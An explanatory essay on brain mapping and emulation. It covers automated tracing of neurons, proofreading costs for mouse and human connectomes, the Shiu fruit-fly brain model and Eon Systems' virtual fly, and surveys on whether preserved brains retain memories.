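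### From pictures to a wiring diagram

The first step is to align the images. Software stitches together the many overlapping images of each section, then stretches and shifts the whole section to match its neighbours. If a section is even 50 nanometres out of place, its thinnest axons line up with whatever runs beside them in the next section.

Segmentation then divides the aligned volume into separate cells. One of the main tools is Google's flood-filling network, which traces one cell at a time. Januszewski and Jain describe it as starting from a single pixel and finding all the others that belong to the same object.

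1. The software picks a starting voxel away from any membrane and marks it as part of a new cell.
2. A neural network takes in a small block of the image around that voxel, together with the marks made so far. For every voxel in the block, it estimates the probability that the voxel belongs to the same cell.
3. If that probability is high at an edge of the block, the software moves the block in that direction and runs the network again. The marked region spreads along the inside of the cell and stops at the membranes.
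4. When the region can't spread any further, the software sets it aside as one object and starts again from an unmarked voxel.

The network's earlier marks help it continue through a blurred patch where the membrane alone would be ambiguous. However, this method needs a lot of computing because the network passes over the same tissue again for each cell. The MICrONS team instead used a network that marks the boundaries of all the cells at once, and other software that groups the voxels between them.

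Segmentation goes wrong in two ways. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) define a split error as two pieces of neuron that should be connected but are not, and a merge error as two unrelated pieces combined into one. Merges are usually harder to repair. A split leaves a loose end that someone can find and reattach, but a merge assigns one neuron's synapses to another, and a few merges can join many neurons into a single object. Teams therefore often set the software to avoid merges, which leaves each neuron in many fragments that they join in a separate step.

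PATHFINDER, which Google released in 2025, uses the shapes of neurons to decide which fragments to join. According to *MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026), the software represents part of a candidate neuron's surface as a cloud of 8,192 points, all within 10 micrometres of a central spot. A classifier then scores how plausible that shape is for a real neuron. The team trained it on correctly traced axons and on false ones they made by sticking two axons together. The software uses the scores to search for the best overall set of joins.

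Other networks, trained on examples that people have marked, find the synapses by recognising dark patches of membrane and clusters of tiny transmitter-filled sacs. The software must also identify the sending and receiving cells, and in flies one sending site often faces several receivers.

The wiring diagram also needs to include which transmitter each neuron releases, because that largely determines whether the neuron excites or inhibits its targets. Electron microscopes do not show transmitters directly. In flies, researchers have trained neural networks to predict the transmitter from a synapse's appearance, using synapses whose transmitter they knew from other experiments. A neuron generally releases the same transmitter or mixture at all its synapses, so software can correct many individual mistakes by combining the predictions for the whole cell. This works only if the segmentation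 is right, because if two neurons have been merged by mistake, the software will combine predictions from synapses that may use different transmitters.

### How errors grow with distance

Even a very low error rate is a problem when an axon crosses many thousands of layers. Suppose the software has a chance p of making a mistake on an axon in any one layer, independently of the other layers. It then traces the axon correctly through n layers with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. An axon 1 millimetre long crosses 50,000 layers of 20 nanometres. The software has a 61% chance of tracing it correctly at an error rate of one in 100,000 layers, and a 95% chance at one in a million. An axon 10 centimetres long crosses five million layers, and the chance of tracing it correctly is below 1% even at one mistake in a million.

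Even when an axon is broken, the part between the cell body and the first break is still attached. If all the errors are splits and the axon doesn't branch, the average share of its length that remains attached is (1 − e^(−np))/(np).

| Chance of error per layer | 1 mm axon: intact | 1 mm axon: average share attached | 10 cm axon: intact | 10 cm axon: average share attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
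| 1 in 100,000 | 61% | 79% | almost never | 2% |
| 1 in 1 million | 95% | 98% | 0.7% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% | 98% |

People tracing neurons in LICONN's expanded tissue took one wrong turn in 0.88 millimetres, or about one per 44,000 layers of this thickness. This suggests that even careful human tracing is far from the bottom row.

Real mistakes cluster at folds, cracks, missing sections and patches of faint stain, and on the thinnest axons, rather than occurring independently as the formula assumes. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more axons without mistakes than the formula predicts, but one damaged spot can break the traces of hundreds of neighbouring axons. Because axons branch, a mistake near the cell body can cut off thousands of synapses, while one near a tip cuts off only a few. Molecular barcodes, which let software match distant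 pieces of a neuron, would avoid much of this problem.

### Proofreading

Proofreaders work mostly with three-dimensional models of the segmented cells. An axon that stops abruptly in healthy tissue has probably been split from the rest of its cell, and an object with two cell bodies is almost certainly two cells merged by mistake. The proofreader checks the original images at the suspicious spot, then joins or cuts the model if needed.

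Correcting traced neurons takes a long time in human tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected in H01, the cubic millimetre of human cortex, and that the original release included only 104 proofread cells. At that pace, correcting all of its roughly 16,000 neurons would take one person 28 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The MICrONS map of mouse cortex also has full corrections for only a subset of its neurons.

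Much of the recent progress has come from training software on old corrections. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained models on the decisions people had made while correcting the map of the male fly's nervous system. The first model made one guided workflow more selective, which kept 90% of its value with a fifth of the work. The second automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person about four years, at two to three minutes a fragment. Attaching them raised the share of connections assigned to proofread neurons by only 1.3 percentage points. Most loose fragments are small, so the last part of a map takes a lot of work for each connection gained.

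A model trained on one animal's corrections may not work on another's. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) address this in *ConnectomeBench2* by training a single model on a shared set of 716,485 expert decisions about splits and merges in mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps. The method in *Probe-EM* (2026) traces neurons without any new training, and it cut manual proofreading time by 33.4%. That reduction is useful to a laboratory correcting a small volume, but a whole mammal's brain requires a reduction of a hundredfold or more.

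### The finished fly maps

The largest maps that people have fully proofread are of fruit fly brains. Google released a fully automated reconstruction of a female fly's brain in 2019. In 2020, Google and its partners published a human-verified map of about half of a female fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons. FlyWire, the first verified map of a whole adult fly brain, followed in 2024. It contains 139,255 neurons, traced through images from Davi Bock's laboratory. According to Asimov Press, digitising that wiring took five years.

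The male fly's map, published in September 2026, came out of a ten-year partnership between Google and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* puts the total at 166,700 neurons. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes the map as fully proofread and annotated. A complete map of a female's brain and nerve cord is also available.

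Rieger and colleagues describe 157 person-years as several times the total proofreading labour for recent insect maps, including FlyWire. That implies a few dozen person-years at most for each map. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, so proofreading its brain with the same effort per neuron would take between 10,000 and 25,000 person-years. The real figure with the same tools would be higher, because mouse neurons are much larger and have more complicated shapes.

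Fly maps are also easier to check, because neurons are so alike from one fly to the next that researchers can match most of them between maps. Around 95% of the cells are shared even between males and females. If a neuron has a branch in one fly and not in another, a proofreader knows where to look for a mistake. Much of a person's wiring is unique to them, so anyone copying it would have to get it right without a second brain for comparison.

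### What PATHFINDER measured

Google's team tested PATHFINDER on a piece of mouse cortex in which people had already corrected every axon, so the team could count the software's errors. PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors in reconstructing axons as the best earlier method. The team estimated that this would let people proofread a mouse brain up to 84 times faster than previously projected.

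According to the Asimov Press essay, PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. This is most likely the volume one person can correct in an hour with PATHFINDER's help. At that rate, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. In a later result from Google, Rieger and colleagues estimate that removing 4.4% of PATHFINDER's remaining errors would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain, which implies a similar total of about 3,600 person-years.

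The team achieved that 4.4% by training the classifier partly on generated neurons. They had only 1,795 corrected axons for training, too few for the classifier to learn from, so they built a second model, MoGen, that turns a random cloud of points into a realistic piece of neuron. Experts could not tell these pieces from real ones. Replacing a tenth of the classifier's false examples with generated ones reduced the number of errors, mostly merges, on axons held back for testing.

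These results are the strongest evidence that proofreading can become much cheaper, but they come from one carefully imaged piece of cortex. A whole brain also contains the cerebellum, the brainstem and long tracts of white matter, where axons run for centimetres beside thousands of near-identical neighbours. Small error rates add up under these conditions, which PATHFINDER's published test does not cover.

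### The price of a mouse brain

The most detailed estimate is in *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British charity that funds medical research. The estimate assumes electron microscopy and the software available at the time. The table combines the report's figures as cited by Asimov Press and Payne.

| Step | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging with 20 electron microscopes | $200–300 million | 5 years |
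| Alignment and segmentation | about $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |

Wellcome estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years, so its cost range is equivalent to $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, or $100 to $300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. That allows just under three hours per neuron, close to what experts spent in H01. The lower end of the cost range also matches the $100 per neuron that Zanichelli and colleagues report for recent zebrafish projects. Payne's breakdown also lists proofreading at $2 billion a year, which would total $14 to $30 billion over 7 to 15 years, so the stated range is only approximate.

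Wellcome's imaging estimate may be too low. It works out to $230 to $340 an hour for the 876,000 hours of imaging that twenty microscopes would provide by running for five years. Zanichelli and colleagues put typical running costs for advanced electron microscopes at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, depending on how heavily they are used. At those rates, imaging would cost between $0.9 and $4.4 billion. A facility that bought its own microscopes and kept them busy could spend less per hour, and Wellcome's estimate depends on that. Even $4.4 billion is well below the cost of proofreading at the middle of Wellcome's range.

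PATHFINDER changes the proofreading estimate most. It would cut Wellcome's 100,000 person-years to 3,700, a 27-fold reduction. (The gain of up to 84 times assumes a more pessimistic starting point.) At the same pay, proofreading would cost between $260 and $780 million. Mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopes would then cost between one and two billion dollars in total, if imaging costs what Wellcome expects and PATHFINDER performs as well in the rest of the brain as it did in cortex.

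### What the $100 million estimate assumes

Max Schons argues in the Asimov Press essay that expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER have made it feasible to map a full mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. His figure is close to the forecast from E11 Bio, which develops the barcodes. Payne expects at least a hundredfold saving over electron microscopy, and thinks mapping later mouse brains might cost tens of millions of dollars each, or perhaps $10 million.

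Each of the three advances works in a small sample, but the estimate needs all of them to work together on a brain.

- **Expansion and imaging.** The essay assumes that laboratories can swell the brain to twenty times its normal size. The largest densely traced volume of expanded tissue is about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is 500,000 times larger. At LICONN's speed, finishing in five years would take nearly 80 microscopes that never stopped. Payne expects light microscopes to match the speed of electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost.
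- **Barcodes.** These have to reach nearly every neuron and stay readable along its whole length. In E11 Bio's published volume, about half of the cells carried any tag at all.
- **Tracing.** PATHFINDER's measured accuracy comes from electron-microscope images. Flood-filling networks have already worked on LICONN's images, so there is good reason to expect the newer software to transfer, but nobody has published an error rate for PATHFINDER and barcodes combined.
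- **Storage.** Payne says that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, ten times Schons's whole budget. The project would have to process the images as they arrived and keep only a compressed version.

The FlyWire team could keep going back to the original images to settle doubtful cases, and later software could trace the same images again. Throwing away most of the data would make both harder, and the brain would no longer exist to be scanned again.

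Even if the whole $100 million budget went to proofreaders, at the lowest pay implied by Wellcome's figures it would buy about 1,400 person-years, less than half of what a mouse brain would need with PATHFINDER alone. Barcodes or better software would therefore have to remove most of the remaining errors. This may well happen, since Google's error rate fell tenfold in one step and AI is still improving quickly. But the $100 million is a forecast for methods that do not yet work at scale, while Wellcome's estimate of billions is for methods that can already do most of the work, though slowly.

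### Scaling the figures to a human brain

These estimates are for a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so multiplying them by 2,400 gives a rough estimate of what a human brain would cost.

| Basis | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, imaging | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |
| Wellcome, proofreading | $7–21 billion | $17–50 trillion |
| Proofreading with PATHFINDER | $260–780 million | $0.6–1.9 trillion |
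| Schons, whole project | $100 million | $240 billion |

Counting neurons instead of volume gives a somewhat lower figure for the older methods. At $100 each, 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. At H01's 3.5 hours each, they would take 150 million person-years.

Multiplying in this way could give a figure that is too high or too low. A project of that size would spread its development costs over far more tissue and buy thousands of microscopes, which should make each one cheaper. About four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are tiny and may need less correction than a cortical cell. But human axons are much longer than a mouse's. If the error rate per layer stayed the same, a smaller share of them would be traced without error, and proofreaders would have more long-distance mistakes to find.

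The table does show how much a human map depends on automation. Even on the lowest of these figures, correcting one with the tools of 2023 would have cost more than a quarter of annual US economic output. With PATHFINDER, the cost falls to about a trillion dollars, which is still too much for one scan. Imaging becomes the main expense only if software or barcodes remove nearly all human correction. A large government programme or a group of very rich companies could then afford the project.

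The images would also need a lot of storage. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain would fill 128 to 180 exabytes even at a coarse 25 nanometres per voxel. A macaque brain, which would probably be scanned first, would need 208 exabytes at 10 nanometres. Coarser voxels save money on storage and imaging, but some of that money would have to be spent on extra proofreading.

### Projects under way

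In 2023, Wellcome recommended that the field aim for a whole mouse connectome within 10 to 15 years, and that funders first pay for technology to make its cost more predictable. The main American effort of this kind, the US National Institutes of Health's BRAIN CONNECTS programme, funds the Harvard-led project to map the area around a mouse's hippocampus. That map was not finished by September 2026, when Januszewski and Jain listed mapping part of the mouse brain among the projects that methods from fly research would help advance. They also said that a fully proofread map of a larval zebrafish's brain, which would be the first for any vertebrate, was upcoming.

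Neither the Harvard project nor the $19 million observatory that Bock leads will map a whole mouse brain. In Britain, UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* records a grant to the Cambridge laboratory where Brenner's group mapped the worm's nervous system. The work is meant to lead from the first vertebrate connectomes "to the mouse and beyond".

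## Turning a wiring diagram into a working model

Before a computer can run a finished connectome, modellers must decide how strongly each synapse acts, whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, and how each neuron converts its inputs into outputs. Electron microscope images show some of this but provide only indirect evidence about the rest.

### What a scan leaves out

Many of the missing properties are molecular. Receptors are proteins that a receiving cell uses to detect a transmitter. Ion channels are pores in the membrane that let charged particles through, and the mix of channels determines how readily a neuron fires and in what pattern. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and protein-like molecules called neuropeptides, can spread beyond a single synapse and change how whole circuits respond.

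| Property | What electron microscopy shows | Can modellers infer the rest from structure? |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic strength | size and number of synapses | roughly, because larger synapses tend to be stronger |
| Excitation or inhibition | shape of the synapse and its contents | usually, by predicting the transmitter |
| Receptor types | almost nothing | partly, from the type of cell |
| Ion channels | almost nothing | partly, from the type of cell |
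| Neuromodulators | the sacs that hold some of them | poorly, because the sacs rarely reveal which substance they hold or which distant cells respond to it |
| Gap junctions | only at very fine resolution | poorly |
| Glia (supporting cells) | shape and position | their influence on signalling is mostly unknown |
| Plasticity rules | the results of past changes | no |

Synaptic strength is the easiest of these to estimate. In 2021 Simone Holler and colleagues in Zurich recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then found the same synapses with an electron microscope. The strength of a connection rose roughly in proportion to the size of its synapses. Synapse size therefore gives relative strengths for one kind of connection. Modellers would need to calibrate other kinds separately, since two synapses of the same size can have different receptors.

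For receptors and channels, the usual plan is to identify a neuron's type from its shape and wiring, then give it the typical properties of that type as measured in other animals. This loses differences between individual cells of the same type, which may matter for copying a person. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), a survey of neuroscientists, lists lasting changes in ion channels among the possible stores of long-term memory. Expansion microscopy could reveal some receptors and channels directly, but only a few at a time.

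Plasticity rules are the hardest to recover. The size of a synapse partly reflects what the animal has already learned, but not how new experience would change the synapse. Researchers would have to work out the rules in living tissue and assign them to synapses by type. A copy with the wrong rules might start with the right memories and then lose them.

### A fly brain from three short equations

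In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) tested how well a brain model works when it includes the wiring but leaves out almost everything else. They simulated 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map of a fly's brain using the leaky integrate-and-fire model, one of the simplest descriptions of a spiking neuron. In this model, a neuron adds up its inputs while its voltage leaks back towards a resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

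For neuron i, with voltage v and synaptic input g, the model is:

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

gᵢ → gᵢ + wⱼᵢ, whenever neuron j fires

The first equation pulls the voltage towards V_rest + g, at a speed set by T. The second makes the input, g, fade at a speed set by τ. The third adds a fixed amount, wⱼᵢ, to the input each time a connected neuron j fires. This weight is the number of synapses from j to i multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, and is positive if j is excitatory and negative if j is inhibitory.

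| Quantity | Where it came from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Connections and number of synapses | the scan | different for each pair of neurons |
| Excitatory or inhibitory | predicted from the look of the synapses | one sign per neuron |
| Resting voltage and threshold | earlier work on flies | −52 and −45 mV for every neuron |
| T and τ | earlier work on flies | 20 and 5 ms for every neuron |
| Delay before a spike takes effect, and pause after firing | earlier work | 1.8 and 2.2 ms for every neuron |
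| Effect of one synapse | tuned by the team | 0.275 mV for every synapse |
| Firing without any input | assumed | zero |

With these values, a single synapse raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. The neuron fires at 7 millivolts above rest, which would take about 160 excitatory synapses acting at the same moment, or about 50 if the cells sending signals through them kept firing 100 times a second.

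The team tuned only one value, the effect of a single synapse. They chose it so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 reached about 80% of its maximum firing rate. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the tube through which the fly feeds.

The team treated the transmitter acetylcholine as excitatory, and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. They counted the 7% of neurons that seemed to release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as ordinary excitatory cells, although these substances often act as neuromodulators. The model leaves out gap junctions, neuropeptides and the shapes of the cells.

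### Testing it on live flies

Turning on the model's sugar sensors activated MN9 in every run. When the team shuffled the connection weights, keeping the same mix of strong and weak ones, MN9 became active in only one of 100 runs. The result therefore depended on the fly's actual wiring.

The team then compared the model with flies they had genetically modified so that light would switch chosen neurons on or off. In the largest test, they activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis.

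| | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

Some of the model's predictions were new. Earlier research had linked taste neurons called Ir94e to an attraction to low levels of salt, but in the model they suppressed MN9. The model also predicted that they would not suppress a response to strong sugar, but that bitter-sensing neurons would block it completely. Experiments on live flies confirmed both predictions. The team also silenced six types of neuron that the model had identified as necessary for responding to water, and five of them were necessary.

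The best evidence that the model had not just been tuned for feeding comes from grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a cell that triggers grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, which might not be obvious from the wiring diagram. Recordings from live flies matched the prediction. In the model, the second group also activates three inhibitory neurons that hold the cell back, which could explain the difference, but the team did not test this in flies.

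The model's mistakes also suggest what it is missing. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but had no such effect in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory and may work by silencing another inhibitory neuron. Neurons in the model don't fire without input, so Phantom had no activity to suppress. Another type, Usnea, is important for feeding in real flies but not in the model. Disabling a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides affected the flies much as silencing the cell did, so Usnea probably relies on neuropeptide signals, which the model leaves out.

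The model's results also depended heavily on the assumption that glutamate is inhibitory. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory instead, bitter and Ir94e neurons lost their suppressing effect, and false positives in the test of 106 cell types rose from 1% to 16%. In real flies, glutamate can excite or inhibit, depending on the receptor, and nobody can yet predict which it does at every connection in the brain.

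### What the 91% measures

The team tested 164 predictions in all, and 91% agreed with the experiments. The predictions were yes-or-no, such as whether a cell responds to sugar or whether silencing it reduces feeding. The result does not mean that the model reproduced 91% of the fly's behaviour or that 91% of its neurons fired correctly. The team warns that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

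The mixture of tests also raised the score. Most of the 106 cell types don't make the proboscis extend, so predicting "no extension" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. The model was right for 101, or 95%. That is a real improvement, but it is more revealing that the model found 10 of the 14 types that did cause extension. On the predictions outside this test, the model was 84% accurate.

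The 91% became widely known in March 2026, when the start-up Eon Systems announced its virtual fly. Techyes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), a copy of an article from The Verge, reports that Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, cited "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining it. The number almost certainly comes from the earlier brain model, which Eon used. That model's lead developer, Philip Shiu, now works at Eon. Eon's announcement, reproduced by Human Progress, instead gives the model 95% accuracy in predicting motor behaviour, which matches the result of the test of 106 cell types. Both figures describe a brain model without a body, so they don't measure how closely Eon's virtual fly behaves like a real one.

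### Inside Eon's virtual fly

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company joined existing models of a fly's brain and body in a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. In Eon's video, the virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats.

1. An event in the virtual world, such as touching sugar or gathering dust, activates the matching sensory neurons.
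2. Shiu's brain model calculates how activity spreads from them.
3. Software reads a few neurons that normally carry commands to the body. Two control turning, one sets forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding.
4. Controllers turn these commands into movements of the body, which change what the fly senses.

The connectome contributed the path from sensory neurons to command neurons. The body came from NeuroMechFly, a separate project that used an X-ray scan to model a fly with 87 joints. Its walking controllers had already learned to imitate real flies. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly an event should stimulate the senses, and how much a command neuron's firing should affect movements, such as the speed of a turn. A second published model supplied activity for the visual system, but Eon calls it somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does.

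Eon's model leaves out the nerve cord's neurons, about 15,000 of which help turn a real fly's brain commands into coordinated leg movements. A map of a fly's whole nervous system, published in June 2026, suggests that this is a serious omission. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports that the map shows local circuits throughout the nervous system working together to coordinate behaviour, which challenges the idea of central control.

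Andregg wrote that Eon had "uploaded a fruit fly". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon, told the company not to make that claim without very good evidence. Other critics argued that the video could reveal little about the brain model. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script telling the fly to groom when dusty, feed at sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that even random signals could look like fly behaviour, because the body's controllers would turn them into neat steps.

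That objection is persuasive for walking but less so for feeding. Random signals might produce a convincing gait, but they wouldn't reliably make the fly stop and eat when it reached food. In the earlier tests, sugar almost never activated MN9 once the connections had been shuffled, so the real wiring probably helps select the right action. The objection about the script is harder to answer, because the script would also select the right action.

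Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington showed that a virtual body's walking can be misleading evidence about the brain model attached to it. The team connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk, The Transmitter reports. In *The digital sphinx*, the trainable part was a separate network linking the worm's brain to the fly's legs, so learning there could make up for the wrong brain. The experiment shows that researchers need to test a wrong or scrambled brain in the same body before crediting the right one for the behavior. Eon's account describes no such comparison, though Eon did not train its link in this way and the experiment does not show that its brain model is wrong.

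Some criticism was too strong. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University told The Verge that the model lacked details such as neurotransmitters and the strength of connections. It does contain estimates of both, inferred from the appearance and number of synapses rather than measured directly. Andregg replied to the critics that uploading has "different levels". Eon was more modest in its technical account, writing that the results do not prove that structure alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour.

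After the male fly's map came out in September 2026, more demonstrations appeared to show fly brains playing video games and controlling a robot. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined how they worked and found that most of those with available source code lacked a full loop from sensing to movement. The maker of one, in which a fly played a rhythm game, said it had been trained too heavily on a single song and could not play others.

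### Why the virtual fly cannot learn

Experience can change only two quantities in Shiu's equations, a neuron's voltage and its synaptic input. Both fade within a fraction of a second unless further activity renews them. The weights that represent the wiring never change, so a virtual fly that had found food in the same place a hundred times would be no better at searching for it the next time.

Flies learn to associate a smell with a reward or punishment in a part of the brain called the mushroom body, where dopamine changes the strength of particular synapses. The connectome shows where these dopamine neurons connect, but the model treats their signals as ordinary excitation. To learn this way, the model would need a rule for how much each synapse changes, how long the change lasts and how it depends on the timing of the dopamine.

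Eon Systems says its simulated fly also largely lacks lasting influences such as hunger, arousal, mating and hormones. A real fly responds differently to the same drop of sugar depending on whether it is hungry or well fed. A copy built this way would lack the ability to learn, which general intelligence requires.

### The worm, forty years on

Scientists published the wiring of the worm C. elegans in 1986, but no one has built a full model of its nervous system and shown that it reproduces a living worm's behavior and internal responses. Simulating the worm's 302 neurons takes very little computing power. The difficulty is finding the right values for the model's parameters.

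Most of the worm's neurons signal through smooth changes in voltage instead of spikes, so a simple threshold like the one in the fly model does not describe them well. The neurons are also tiny and hard to reach with electrodes, and physiologists have recorded directly from only a minority of the types. The original map shows which cells connect at synapses, but not whether each synapse excites or inhibits.

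Signals also travel outside the wiring. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons and found that the responses differed from the predictions of models based on the anatomy. Tests on mutant worms showed that part of the difference came from chemicals released outside synapses. Shiu and colleagues cite this result as a warning about their own model, which leaves out such signals.

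Partial models of the worm do work. OpenWorm, a volunteer project, has been building a virtual worm since 2011. In 2024 a Chinese team presented BAAIWorm, which combined 136 detailed neurons with a soft body and could wriggle towards food. The team adjusted the model's connection strengths so that its neural activity resembled recordings from real worms. Zanichelli and colleagues report that such models reproduce specific behaviours, but that the field has no standard tests for judging an emulation. They think a model should predict normal activity, respond correctly when someone disturbs its neurons, and work in a body.

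The fly model's successes are similar to the worm model's. Feeding and grooming in the fly, like the worm's retreat from a touch on the head, depend on short pathways from sensory input to movement, whose output a modeller can hope to predict without knowing every detail. A full emulation would also have to reproduce what the animal does over hours, when its internal state and past experience matter more.

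Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists, and the median respondent gave even odds of a worm emulation by about 2045, nearly sixty years after the worm's wiring was mapped.

### Different settings, the same activity

A model could match a brain's recorded activity perfectly and still have the wrong internal values. Suppose a neuron's output is a × w × r, where r is the firing rate of the cell before it, w is the strength of the connection and a is the neuron's responsiveness. Recording both cells reveals only the product a × w. If the true values are a = 3 and w = 2, a model with a = 2 and w = 3 will fit every recording. But if a neuromodulator then raises a by 1, the true product becomes 8 and the model's becomes 9, so the model no longer matches the neuron.

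Real circuits have the same problem on a much larger scale. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated a small group of nerve cells that controls part of a crustacean's stomach, using a model with three cells. They tried more than 20 million combinations of cell properties and synaptic strengths, and about 450,000 produced a rhythm within the range biologists had measured in real animals. Some of these were very different from one another.

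The fly model shows the effect too. When Shiu's team weakened every synapse by 30% and made the sensory neurons fire faster to compensate, 90% of the model's predictions stayed the same. This is reassuring for a study of feeding, because the conclusions don't depend on an exact synaptic strength that nobody knows, but it is a problem for copying an individual brain, because many wrong copies could pass the same test.

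Disturbing the circuit can separate settings that look the same when it runs normally. Activating or silencing single cells, as the Princeton team did in worms, reveals cause and effect. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend collecting such data along with wiring and molecular information from the same small animals, to find out which details matter before attempting a mammal. Very few datasets currently combine activity and wiring from one individual, and those that do often lack the molecular information.

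### Predicting the neurons nobody recorded

In the example with a and w, a scan that measured w would make it possible to determine a from recordings. In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar investigated whether this works in a large network, where most neurons have no recordings (*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*).

Researchers created an artificial "teacher" network and trained a "student" network with exactly the same connections and connection strengths to reproduce the teacher's activity. The student was not given the properties of the individual neurons, such as how strongly each one responded to its input. The connectome alone often left the student's activity almost unconstrained. Even when a student learned to perform the teacher's task, its neurons could behave quite differently from the teacher's. But when it was also given recordings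 from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it could correctly predict the activity of the rest. The number of neurons that had to be recorded depended mostly on how complex the teacher's activity was, and much less on the size of the network.

This suggests that researchers may not have to record from every neuron. The same theory can also identify the most useful cells to record. However, the student started with the exact strength of every connection, while a real scan gives only estimates. Real neurons also have more unknown properties than the artificial ones, and neuromodulators can change those properties from hour to hour.

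Knowing what a circuit does can partly replace recordings of its activity. The visual model that Eon borrowed, published by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues in 2024, used the wiring of 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system. The team found the model's 734 unknown values by training it to detect motion. The trained model predicted many responses that other scientists had measured in real flies. This worked because researchers knew what the circuit was for, but no comparably simple task defines what a whole human brain should do.

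Tests on a whole vertebrate brain have begun. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the first standard benchmarks for predicting a brain's future activity from past recordings and its connectome. One of them, ZAPBench, uses recordings from a larval zebrafish whose wiring the same researchers are reconstructing. Once they finish, they can measure how much the connectome improves predictions of that fish's activity.

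### What neuroscientists and physicians think preserved brains retain

This matters most for memory. A typical fly's properties may be good enough for a model of feeding, but a person's memories depend on details that differ from one brain to the next. A better scan might find those details, but only if they survive in the preserved structure.

Most neuroscientists think that synapses are the main store of long-term memories. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) found that the great majority of studies supported a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence was still missing. Patients keep their long-term memories after surgeons cool them until electrical activity in their brains stops, which is indirect evidence for a physical store of some kind.

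Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie have surveyed two professions about whether preservation could keep memories. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026) reports their survey of US doctors. In both surveys, they asked respondents to imagine preservation that had gone well.

| | Neuroscientists | US physicians |
|---|---|---|
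| Date | August to October 2024 | October 2025 |
| Respondents | 33 researchers on the physical basis of memory, 279 people from computational neuroscience conferences | 150 primary care doctors, 184 other specialists |
| Recruitment | email, with response rates of 12.1% and 7.3% | an online platform for doctors, until quotas were full |
| What a preserved brain might keep | enough information "to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories" | "a significant amount" of the information behind memory and personality, so that revival might one day be possible |
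| Median probability | 41% | 25.5% |
| Spread | two groups, around 10% and 75% | medians of roughly 20 to 30% across specialties |

The neuroscientists disagreed sharply: many thought it unlikely and many others likely, with few answers near the median of 41%. The median was lower among the memory researchers (30%) than in the conference group (50%), but there were only 33 memory researchers, so the difference could be due to chance. Respondents' self-rated knowledge of memory had no clear relationship with their answers.

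The neuroscientists also estimated the chance of success at a harder task, building an emulation that "accurately reproduces the long-term memory behavior of the original brain". Their median estimate was 40% if researchers had only a structural map of that brain and recordings from other members of the species, and 62% if they also had recordings from the same individual's cells. Respondents evidently expected those recordings to supply information missing from the structural map.

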